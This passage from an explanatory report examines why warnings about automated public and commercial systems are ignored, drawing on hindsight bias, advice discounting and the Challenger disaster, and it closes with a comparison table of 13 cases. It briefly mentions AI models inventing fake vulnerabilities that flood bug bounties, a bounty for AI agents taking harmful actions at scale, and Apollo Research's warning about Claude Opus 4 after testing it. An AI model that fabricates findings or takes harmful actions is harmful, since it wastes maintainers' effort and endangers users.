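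In March 2026 OpenAI partly reversed its position and opened a separate bounty for safety problems and misuse, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action at scale (OpenAI (2026)). Quinn reports that the top reward is $7,500, less than a tenth of the maximum for a security flaw. Outsiders can now earn a reward for showing that a model already misbehaves, but the program doesn't obviously cover explanations of why a model will misbehave after its next update.

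## How often are outside warnings wrong, and when is it still right to act on them?

Most of the warnings described so far are known because something went wrong, and journalists and inquiries then found the people who had predicted it. Nobody holds an inquiry into a benefits system that worked, so if a campaign group wrongly predicted disaster, its warning was probably forgotten. Famous cases therefore show that outsiders are sometimes right, but not how often.

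Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose public bodies launch 200 automated systems and 20 of them fail.

| | Failed | Worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders warned | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Nobody warned | 4 | 126 | 130 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Suppose 16 of 70 warnings come true, and those 16 cover 80% of all failures. A researcher who studies only the failures would find that most had been correctly predicted, and would see none of the false alarms. But an official deciding whether to act on a warning needs to know what share of warnings come true, which in this example is 23%. Nobody seems to have measured this share for real government systems.

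Clarke and Eddy's checklist has the same weakness, because it draws heavily on disasters that somebody foresaw. The traits they found in people who warned correctly may be just as common among people whose warnings proved wrong.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome also makes an old warning look more convincing than it was. Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975, in experiments reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so most of them were misinformed.

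Students who read only the description gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised estimates, with students who read that the Gurkhas had won giving a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who read only the description. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

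The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who believed that the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 for those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Something similar probably happens when an inquiry reads a department's old emails after one of them has turned out to be right.

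In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still overestimated how well they would have predicted it, so telling an inquiry's members to disregard the outcome probably won't prevent this bias.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. A 2021 study with 890 people confirmed the effect in the second experiment and found it to be medium-sized. Two later studies, which also looked at symptoms of depression, did not find it. Hindsight bias is probably real, but it may be less dependable than its fame suggests.

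Hindsight bias is also fairly modest. By Fischhoff's calculation, hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If that applied to one of the 70 warnings above, people would look back on a 23% chance as about 37%. This does little to excuse the officials behind Robodebt, whose lawyers had told them in writing that the scheme might be unlawful. It is a better defence for OpenAI, whose testers had said only that GPT-4o felt slightly off.

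### When a warning that is probably wrong is worth a pause

Suppose pausing a launch to check the system causes 1 unit of harm, and a system failure causes 20. If the chance of failure is p, going ahead causes an expected harm of 20p, so pausing is better when p is above 5%. A launch that outsiders have warned about has a 23% chance of failing, so it is right to pause all 70, even though 54 of the checks will find nothing wrong.

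| Policy | Pauses | Failures | Total cost | Cost to the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 20 | 400 | 40 |
| Pause after a warning | 70 | 4 | 150 | 78 |
| Pause every launch | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Acting on the 54 false alarms causes 54 units of loss, while acting on the 16 correct warnings prevents failures that would have caused 320. Launches that nobody warned about have a 3% chance of failing, so they should go ahead.

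Failures in this example are common enough that pausing every launch would be better than ignoring every warning. The warnings make it possible to pick out the 130 launches that don't need a pause. But a lack of warnings is reassuring only if outsiders knew how the system worked, and with Michigan's MiDAS they probably didn't.

The last column assumes that the decision maker bears the whole loss from a pause but only 2 of the 20 units lost in a failure. The rest falls on other people, such as students who lose university places or claimants who get false debts. A pause then benefits the decision maker only if 2p is more than 1, so the chance of failure has to exceed 50%, and no warning in the example comes close to that. If the decision maker ignores all the warnings, their own loss is 40 units instead of 78, but the total loss for everyone is 400 instead of 150.

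An intelligent official who understands a string of correct warnings can therefore still ignore them. Better evidence would help only if it raised the estimated chance of failure above 50%. The alternative is to shift more of the loss onto the official. If they bore 5 of the 20 units, the threshold would fall to 20%, and pausing after a warning would be in their own interest.

All this depends on several assumptions:

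- **A pause always finds and fixes the fault.** If it works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 10%, which is still well below 23%.
- **A pause is cheap.** If it costs 5 units, the threshold is 25% and the warnings fall just short. By August 2020, postponing the A-level results would have disrupted university admissions, so a late warning needed to be more certain than an early one.
- **Every warning is equally good.** In practice, a specific warning from someone who has done the sums should count for more than a general complaint.
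- **Outsiders don't change their behaviour.** If any letter could delay a launch, opponents of a project would have a reason to send one whether or not they believed it. If they did this to every project, a warning would carry no information.
- **Reading a warning costs nothing.** This is roughly true if a department gets one letter from a welfare group, but not if it gets hundreds.

### The flood of bug reports in 2026

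Software security comes closest to having a complete list of right and wrong warnings, because developers normally judge every report. Unlike most of the warnings discussed here, a bug report claims that a flaw already exists, and developers can check whether it does. The accuracy of bug reports is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts about welfare systems, but the reports do show what happens when warnings take almost no effort to produce.

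The best figures come from curl, a free data-transfer tool that much other software relies on. More than 15% of the security reports it received used to be correct. By 2025 the share had fallen below 5%, as people reported flaws that AI models had invented, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Volunteers then had to check more than 20 reports, on average, to find one real vulnerability. The project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

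The quality of reports then recovered. That April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that 15% to 16% of reports were correct again. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Twice as many reports with at least three times the accuracy means about six times as many real vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers went from too many false alarms to too many correct warnings, which they found harder, and they refused all security reports for the whole of July to rest.

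Stenberg was delighted with the break and knew of no harm from it, though he said it was too early to be sure. A quiet month is weak evidence that the reports were safe to ignore, because most months would pass without a highly severe flaw anyway. The curl project has given only about three flaws that rating since 2021.

Apple also struggled to keep up. In June 2026 it limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once, and made anyone who reached the limit wait 30 days. Apple blamed "the growing volume of AI-generated security submissions across the industry" in a statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense*. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that many submissions came from amateurs who hadn't checked the AI's output, and that real findings were getting lost among them.

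Bynario, a seven-person security firm, told the Financial Times that Apple's limit on security bug reports had delayed genuine findings. The firm had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks, including a way to take full control of a Mac. Accounts differ on whether Apple accepted five of its reports this year before blocking the rest, or blocked those five. Apple replied that researchers "can easily request an increase", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing the findings after the newspaper took up the story. Similarly, OpenAI dealt with Patrick Wardle's report only after he had bypassed the official channel.

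Apple had good reason to act, because checking a report takes far longer than generating one. But limiting how many reports each researcher can submit is a poor way to sort good reports from bad, since it stops a firm from submitting 50 real findings but lets 50 amateurs submit one false finding each. Apple's Target Flags, announced in October 2025, are a better idea because they let researchers submit proof of a break-in that software can verify, so a correct report doesn't have to wait for a human reviewer.

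Google went further than Apple. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through its open-source bounty program from 1 October 2026, because the "vast majority" of automated reports were invalid. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that some earlier reports had described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. Google's experience is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's view that invented reports had practically vanished by the spring. One possible reason for the difference is that Google was still offering money for such reports after curl had closed its bounty.

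### Warnings that did not come true

In November 2026 curl received 45 warnings at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) reports that five were minor vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, and three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and the maintainers would have created the vulnerability it described if they had followed its advice. Acting on a false warning can sometimes do more harm than a delay.

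Accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as being right. Only 11% of these 45 reports identified a vulnerability, but 91% identified a real mistake in the code. The same scanner had already found one of curl's worst flaws in years, which Anthropic reported in September. In rare conditions, that flaw could let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings stay this trivial, but curl would then risk missing another serious flaw.

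The best-known warning about computers that didn't come true on the predicted scale was about the year 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. On 1 January 2000, a pension program that did this could subtract 40 from 0 and calculate that someone born in 1940 was −40 years old. Some people warned that banks and power grids would collapse. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and the date passed with few serious failures.

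Programmers found and fixed faulty date calculations, which probably prevented many ordinary failures, but the forecasts of general breakdown were exaggerated. Those who had given the warnings replied that the repairs had prevented the harm, but some countries that had done much less to prepare also avoided the predicted collapse.

Anyone whose forecast fails can say that precautions worked, so that claim needs separate evidence. For the year 2000 bug, an organisation could keep an unrepaired copy of a program, set its clock forward and see what happened. Where such a test is impossible, the next best check is to compare places that took precautions with similar places that didn't.

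### Recording and scoring forecasts in advance

Fischhoff pointed out that a single forecast is hard to judge. If somebody had put the chance of a nuclear war in the 1960s at 7%, or at 98.6%, nobody could prove them wrong, whereas a forecast of 100% would certainly have been mistaken. To find out how accurate outsiders are, somebody has to collect many of their forecasts before the outcomes are known.

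A public register could be used to measure how often outside warnings are wrong. Each entry would give the date, the expected failure, how it would be measured, a deadline and a probability. In July 2020, for example, an outsider might have entered an 80% chance that Ofqual's model would lower at least 35% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Someone other than the forecaster or the system's owner would decide whether the prediction had come true. The register would also have to list every launch, including those nobody warned about, to avoid repeating the mistake of starting from the failures.

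The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 30% would have scored 0.49.

The 200 invented launches show why outsiders should give probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about any particular system and gives each a 10% chance of failure gets an average score of 0.09, where lower is better. Outsiders who say they are certain that the 70 systems they warn about will fail and the other 130 won't are wrong 58 times and score 0.29, which is much worse. If they use the same information to give the first group a 23% chance of failure and the second 3%, they score about 0.08.

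The Brier score can also undervalue a warning. Heeding the warnings cut the total cost from 400 to 150, but the score improved only from 0.09 to 0.08. The score weights a false alarm and a missed failure equally, but here the failure costs 20 times as much as the pause. A register should therefore also include an estimate of how much acting on each outsider's warnings would have saved.

Forecasts would have to be conditional on the system launching unchanged, so they could not be scored if a warning stopped the launch. Outsiders could partly solve this by also forecasting the results of a pilot. For example, before Amsterdam's pilot, Hans de Zwart could have forecast how much more often Smart Check would wrongly flag migrant women. To score that forecast, the city would have had to publish the error counts for that group.

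Curl already runs something close to a public register. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities on a public page, where each report gets one label while the maintainers assess it and another once they have decided how serious it is. Anyone can read the verdict and dispute it. But the maintainers are judging their own software, which is a weakness. They have also narrowed their definition of a vulnerability, so a fall in the share of correct reports wouldn't necessarily mean the reports had got worse.

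HackerOne, the service through which curl receives its more serious reports, also tracks the reputation of the people who send them. Reporters lose reputation when a project rejects a report as invalid, which Stenberg calls a "mild deterrence" in *curl bug-bounty stats* (daniel.haxx.se). This discourages careless reports, but a heavy penalty would discourage useful ones too. If outsiders lost as much for a false alarm as they gained for a correct warning, they would do best to keep quiet about anything less than 50% likely to happen, and they would send none of the 70 warnings in the example.

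## What does research say about why correct warnings are dismissed?

An official who bears little of the harm from a failure has a reason to ignore even a good warning. This conflict of interest could explain many of the cases by itself. If it does, we would expect officials to welcome advice that suits them and resist advice that doesn't, largely regardless of who gives it. Psychologists, sociologists and management researchers have offered other explanations, but these add something only if their predictions differ.

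### The deaf effect

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey, who study information systems, interviewed auditors who had reported serious trouble in software projects. Managers had often continued anyway, and Keil and Robey called this the "deaf effect". Interviews couldn't show what caused it, so Keil and other researchers ran role-playing experiments.

Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who receives a report of serious problems and must decide whether to put the system into use or hold it back for more testing. Cuellar varied how credible the person reporting the problems was and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the message was, and those who found it relevant were more willing to hold the system back. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf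 Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, had already found that credibility mattered. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, concluded that people ignore bad news from someone who lacks either credibility or the official role. A parent or benefits claimant who warns about an algorithmic system may well lack both.

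How people respond to a warning also depends on whose side the messenger seems to be on. In two experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (*Collaborative partner or opponent*, 2016) presented the messenger as either a partner or an opponent. People took the warning more seriously, and were less willing to continue the project, when it came from a partner. Similarly, 88 experienced American managers who played the owner of a troubled project at an insurance company were more willing to change course when they saw the auditor as a partner.

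These results are less damning than the name "deaf effect" suggests. The managers' instructions described the opponent as untrustworthy, and ignoring such a person may be sensible. Participants in a role-play also can't check the warning, so they have to rely heavily on the messenger's reputation. The experiments don't show that people would ignore strong evidence from a stranger.

If the deaf effect is the main reason warnings are dismissed, decision makers should heed a warning from a credible person whose job includes giving it. The messenger's credibility and role should matter little if the main reason is a conflict of interest. Rhode Island's launch is evidence against the deaf effect as the main reason, because the state went ahead despite a warning from the federal food stamp regulator, which had both the expertise and the official role.

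### Hostility to outside critics

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, ran three experiments on how people react to comments about a group they belong to. People accepted praise equally well from members of the group and from outsiders, but they were more defensive about criticism when it came from an outsider. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

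Knowing the group well doesn't seem to help an outside critic. Australians were as defensive towards a foreign critic who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as towards one who had never visited, according to the University of Queensland's *Its ok if we say it no one else can* (2004). Hornsey and Imani (2004) looked for the reason in three more experiments, reported in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*. People saw insiders as better informed, but the more important difference was that they thought insiders meant to be constructive.

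The effect might come from loyalty to one's own group, or from a general rule that people should criticise only their own side. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, tested this on 808 ethnic Dutch adults in a representative survey. Each read about a man in the city of Gouda who had put up a poster about the reception of refugees. The man was always born and raised in the Netherlands, but had either a typical Dutch name or a Middle Eastern one. Participants rated their agreement with the poster from 1 to 7:

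| Poster | Dutch name | Middle Eastern name |
|---|---|---|
| "The Dutch are the problem" | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| "Refugees are the problem" | 2.96 | 3.21 |

The man with the Dutch name did worse when he blamed refugees, so the participants seem to have followed the general rule. If loyalty were the explanation, he should have done better with both posters. The effect was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Average agreement was below the midpoint in all four versions, so participants on average disagreed even with an insider, though less strongly.

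The evidence for the intergroup sensitivity effect is decent but not overwhelming. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the classic studies were too small to be reliable. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports that the effect replicated among African American, European American and Latino students.

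"The Dutch are the problem" is an insult without evidence, whereas Duong sent MPs three years of school results. Officials might react differently to a statistical argument than to a hostile poster, although people who built a system may take criticism of it personally.

Warnings from employees have also failed, including Colleen Taylor's at Robodebt and those of the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives. A conflict of interest explains both cases better than hostility to outsiders, which predicts that employees should succeed with arguments that fail when outsiders make them. Such hostility may explain the contempt that OpenAI's head of security showed for Hacktron, but the company still fixed the flaw.

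### Discounting advice

People also give too little weight to advice when nobody is criticising them and they have every reason to listen. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to guess the dates of 15 historical events. Each then saw another student's guess for the same event and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Yaniv measured how far they moved towards the advice:

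weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average weight given to the adviser's estimate was 0.27. Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. A weight of 0.27 moves the student's final guess to 1885. Yaniv worked out from the correct answers that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. In this example, that weight gives 1872, which is closer to the actual date of 1869.

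Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. This fits the finding that students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons of their own, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. In a second study, with 48 people, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own guess and 0.17 to advice far from it. So a team of experts who expect success is especially likely to discount an outsider's prediction of disaster.

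Later research largely supports the basic finding. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, call it "very robust". Across 129 samples with about 17,000 participants, the average weight given to advice is 0.39, rising to 0.48 when people think the adviser is good. But people often reject advice outright, which these averages don't show. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference paper, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised between the advice and their own view, but in some studies they more often rejected the advice completely, and they seldom adopted it in full. People have less room to compromise when deciding whether to launch or wait than when estimating a date.

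The wording of a warning can matter too. In six preregistered experiments with 3,411 people, Milyavsky and Gvili, in *Advice taking vs combining opinions*, found that people gave the same estimates more weight when the estimates were labelled as advice than as opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that an adviser's good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain, so a false alarm could damage an outsider's reputation more than a correct warning would improve it.

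In their review *Social information use*, Acerbi and colleagues found that no single theory fully explains why people discount advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting may even be sensible, because people who trust too easily outside the laboratory can suffer serious consequences.

Discounting is also too weak to explain most of the ignored warnings. Suppose an official thinks a grading algorithm has a 5% chance of giving thousands of students the wrong grades, and an outsider says 80%. If the official gives the outsider's estimate the average weight Yaniv found, their own estimate rises to about 25%. The official has taken the warning seriously, so if they still do nothing, there must be another reason. People can also learn from advice they underuse. In Schultze and colleagues' three experiments, people who had received advice made better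 first guesses on new questions, particularly if the advice was good.

Yaniv's students discounted advice even though they had nothing to defend and were paid to be accurate, so a conflict of interest can't explain their behaviour. If the same discounting were the main problem in government, officials would also underrate advice they wanted to hear. But in the Robodebt case, Social Services sent the Ombudsman the legal opinion that supported income averaging and held back the one that didn't, which suggests a conflict of interest.

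### How a danger becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find a conflict of interest when she began studying the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had warned against launching in the cold, and NASA needed frequent flights to earn money from satellite companies. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report made the disaster look like the work of "amoral, calculating managers".

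Vaughan reconstructed nearly ten years of decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets from archives of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, and the evidence changed her mind. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998), which summarizes the research, concludes that the managers had followed NASA's rules, including where official investigators thought they had broken them.

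Some of the boosters had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers treated the damage as a sign of greater risk. They then looked for a cause, found one that seemed specific to that flight, fixed it and classed the remaining risk as acceptable. The next flights usually went well. Each decision became the starting point for the next, so engineers gradually accepted more damage. If all the damage had appeared at once, they would probably have been alarmed. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

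Wider pressures at NASA helped warnings go unheeded before the Challenger launch. The agency was under pressure to keep to its schedule, and its engineers trusted numbers and procedures more than intuition. Information was also scattered across a large organisation, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy". On the eve of the launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-4o when it gave more weight to good test results than to its testers' unease.

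People who have normalised a danger think they are doing their job properly, so they should be willing to write down their reasons, whereas people with a conflict of interest have more reason to hide theirs. Normalisation also takes time. It can't explain Ofqual's decision to launch, because the model had never graded a real student and there were no earlier problems to get used to. Robodebt fits Vaughan's account better in one respect, because the department treated each debt the tribunal set aside as a separate error and carried on. But its officials had left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, which they are unlikely to have done if they considered it normal.

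Vaughan's account rests mainly on one disaster, and nobody knows how many organisations get used to faults that never cause harm. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam insulation struck its wing, is a second case. The investigation's findings were similar to Vaughan's, but both disasters involved the same agency, and Vaughan sat on the investigation board.

Vaughan also cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two showed officials carefully weighing costs and benefits. This is good evidence against deliberate calculation as the usual explanation. It's weaker evidence against a conflict of interest, because a savings target can influence a whole department without anyone making such a calculation.

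### Choosing not to know

The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies people who benefit from never investigating a danger, unlike Vaughan's engineers, who misjudged one they had studied for years. In an interview with New Humanist, she defines strategic ignorance as the ability to exploit unknowns "to gain or to maintain power".

In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. McGoey argues that in drug regulation, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show who knew least about whether a drug was safe and effective. Claiming ignorance makes sense after something has gone wrong, because people who knew about the danger may be liable. An official who expects an inquiry to produce an unwelcome answer is therefore better off stopping it early.

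Strategic ignorance is one way of acting on a conflict of interest, so the two explanations aren't really rivals. But strategic ignorance makes the distinctive prediction that officials will turn down information even when it is free. At Robodebt, Human Services halted a request for legal advice and paid for a consultants' report that it never received. The deaf effect and advice discounting can't easily explain this, because officials stopped both pieces of work before there was a finished message to ignore. If they had simply misjudged the risk, they would have had no reason to refuse a report they had paid for.

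Motive is hard to prove because an official who is avoiding bad news and one who is merely busy can leave the same gap in the files. McGoey interprets cases without a comparison group, which can show that ignorance was useful to someone but not how often people choose it deliberately. The Royal Commission and the anti-corruption investigators reached different conclusions about Kathryn Campbell's part in halting the legal advice. They were answering different questions, but the outcome shows how hard it is to hold people responsible for information they deliberately avoided.

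### Predictable surprises

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins examine leaders who were caught out by events even though they had all the information they needed to foresee them. Their main examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, which followed years of official reports on weak airport security, and the collapse of the energy company Enron.

On their account, leaders have to recognise a threat, give it priority and then get people to act, and they can fail at any of these stages. Some of the causes are psychological. People tend to think that things are going better than they are, and they dislike accepting a sure loss now to avoid an uncertain one later. A leader who does accept it may get no credit, because nobody sees the disaster that was prevented. Other causes are organisational, such as information scattered across departments, or political, such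 as lobbying by groups that profit from the status quo.

This list is sensible, but so broad that almost any ignored warning fits it. Bazerman and Watkins also chose their main cases after the disasters had happened, as Clarke and Eddy often did. Enron is a partial exception. The list's political causes include conflicts of interest, and Bazerman and two colleagues had argued in 1997 that auditors who depend on their clients for money can't be independent. That was a real forecast, although Bazerman was also one of the people judging it.

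The psychological part of Bazerman and Watkins's explanation can be tested separately. If it is right, leaders will neglect a danger even when they would suffer from the failure themselves, whereas if the cause were a conflict of interest, they would then take care. England's exam results offer some support for the psychological explanation, because ministers went ahead even though they would be humiliated if the grades failed. But by August the danger was only days away, so neglect of the distant future can't be the reason. Optimism or reluctance to abandon a plan seems more likely.

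### From students to ministers

Most of the experimental evidence comes from students or members of the public, and none comes from ministers. Participants in the advice studies usually deal with a stranger once, through a computer, on a question that doesn't matter to them, whereas ministers deal with the same advisers for months. Trust and reputation probably matter more in that setting, but so do promises to colleagues and fear of embarrassment, which Yaniv's experiments deliberately left out.

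Vaughan makes a related criticism of studies that ask managers how they would behave in imagined cases of corporate crime. The researchers tell managers that an action is illegal and spell out the consequences. At work nobody labels the choice so clearly, and managers also depend on the organisation for their living. The deaf-effect experiments have a similar weakness. Researchers tell participants that somebody has found serious problems and then ask for a decision, but a real project leader can ask for another report before deciding.

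Officials may be worse listeners than students. Yaniv's better-informed participants discounted advice more, and officials usually know more about their own system than an outsider does. In *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), a thesis based on three experiments and a case study, Cuellar found that people were more likely to ignore bad news if they had an illusion of control or thought their surroundings were highly political. Both conditions are presumably common in a minister's office.

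The experiments can show that people underuse good advice even when they have no motive to ignore it. They can't show how much this bias matters compared with the desire to save money or meet a release date, because participants rarely have that much at stake. Every participant also receives the warning, whereas in Rhode Island the federal letters may never have reached the governor.

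## Which conditions separate heeded warnings from ignored ones?

Nari Johnson and colleagues looked for patterns across real systems in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, which compares 24 contested systems that their owners had abandoned with 16 that were still in use.

The team found candidate cases in three databases of harmful algorithms, in earlier research, through web searches and by asking campaigners and academics. It chose 40 from many fields that had enough public evidence to reconstruct what happened. It stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new themes. Because the sample isn't random, the figures don't mean that 60% of campaigns succeed. The team counted a system as abandoned if at least one user stopped using it. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, therefore counts as abandoned even though some American police departments kept it after others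 had dropped it.

Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, although some campaigns skip a phase or return to an earlier one:

1. Discovery: outsiders learn that a system exists or does harm.
2. Diagnosis: they gather evidence, for instance by testing the system or requesting documents.
3. Dissemination: they publicise their findings.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds to the critics, or tries to discredit them.
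5. Decision: the owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or a court or legislature bans it.
6. Death: the owner moves to something else and may or may not correct past decisions.

These phases can take days or years. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of harmful dieting advice from Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot. A vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying, but two days after the post the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. In 2021 Human Rights Watch began investigating an algorithm that allocates cash aid in Jordan, and it published its findings in 2023. The government was still using the algorithm when Johnson's study came out in 2024.

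By comparing quick abandonments with slow ones, the team identified seven factors that seemed to matter:

- whether the people affected use the system themselves or an official uses it on them
- what the owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the public knows about it
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether lawmakers and regulators are willing to act

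The team relied on public sources, and few owners had publicly explained why they abandoned a system. Public accounts can also be wrong. Johnson and colleagues write that the Dutch court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of low-income people. That sounds like the childcare benefits scandal. The system the court stopped was SyRI, which officials had hardly used.

### Cancelled systems and warnings of war

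*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Governments stopped 31 of them after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans, many of them on facial recognition, though some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban. Excluding the bans, 31 of 43 systems (72%) had been in use before governments stopped them.

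The most common factor in these decisions was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which Redden and colleagues recorded in 31 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society was a factor in 26, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. They recorded 147 factors for 61 systems, or about 2.4 each, so it is hard to say which one led to a given decision.

A list of cancelled systems can't show whether criticism works, because critics may have attacked the same share of the systems that governments kept. Johnson's study includes systems that survived, but critics had attacked all 40 systems in it, so it can show only which kinds of criticism and which kinds of system are associated with abandonment.

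Research on foreign policy is more sympathetic to officials. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines warnings about conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine, and how three governments and three international organisations received them. The chapter on campaign groups, *Outside-In Warnings*, draws on interviews with 154 people from such groups and think tanks, and on 127 interviews with journalists and officials. It concludes that most reports on foreign crises did not clearly announce a warning, or hedged it heavily.

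The book chapter *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019) lists six main factors. Two concern the people who warn: how capable and credible the insiders are, and how actively a small group of highly credible outsiders gets involved. The other four are how hard the danger is to diagnose, how much is politically at stake, what else competes for attention, and which policies officials already favour.

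Meyer and colleagues also found that outsiders influence the warnings that insiders give, as happened with Carney's article on Robodebt. An outsider's warning can therefore have some effect even if the minister never reads it.

### The cases side by side

The table compares 13 outside warnings about the systems described so far. It leaves out employees' warnings, and systems such as Michigan's for which no early outside warning is known.

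| System | Who warned | How specific | Access to details | Veto power | Deadline or promised saving | Who would bear the harm | Alternative | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's A-levels | A parent, MPs, statisticians | High | Outline only | None | Results day | Students | Teachers' grades | Acknowledged only |
| Robodebt | Welfare groups, lawyers | High | None before launch | None until the lawsuits | Most of A$1.7 billion | Benefit recipients | Manual checks | Website improved; averaging acknowledged only |
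| SyRI | State advisers | High | Draft law | None | None known | People flagged | Narrower data use | Safeguards added; main objection acknowledged only |
| Smart Check | Welfare panel, digital rights expert | High | Good | None | €2.4 million a year | Welfare applicants | Caseworkers | Inputs changed; demand to stop acknowledged only |
| Indiana's benefits | Union, researchers, a senator | High | Plans and Texas's example | None | $500 million over ten years | Benefit recipients | Local offices | Some precautions; launched |
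| Rhode Island's benefits | Federal regulator | High | Good | Weak | $16 million in the first partial year | Benefit recipients | Old systems | Delayed once, then acknowledged only |
| US visa screening | Technology experts, civil society groups | High | Published request to suppliers | None | None known | Visa applicants | Contract staff | Software dropped; link unclear |
| Apple's photo scanning | Privacy groups | High | Published design | None | No promised saving | Apple's customers | No scanning | Heeded |
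| Australian disability assessments | Disability groups, advisory council | Medium | Public plans and a trial | State ministers | Pressure on costs | Disabled people | Existing process | Heeded |
| Gladsaxe's child model | Press critics | Mixed | Partial | Ministry and parliament | None known | Families | Support team | Stopped; link unclear |
| Grok's photo limit | Fifteen campaign groups | High | As users | Regulators, who did not use it | None known | People in the photos | Keep the limit | Ignored by regulators |
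| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research | High | Tested the model | None | None known | Anthropic and its users | More training | Heeded, perhaps for other reasons |
| OpenAI's staff accounts | Hacktron | High | Could demonstrate the flaw | None | None known | OpenAI and its staff | A repair | Heeded |

Decision makers heeded four of these warnings. Two more plans stopped for reasons that are hard to separate, and in the other seven cases the main warning changed nothing.

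The last column simplifies a good deal. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues against sorting intelligence warnings into successes and failures, and rates them on three scales: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and how receptive those people were. The warnings from Rhode Island's regulator would score well on the first scale and badly on the third. Their score on the second is uncertain because the letters may never have reached the governor.

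### Expertise and specific warnings

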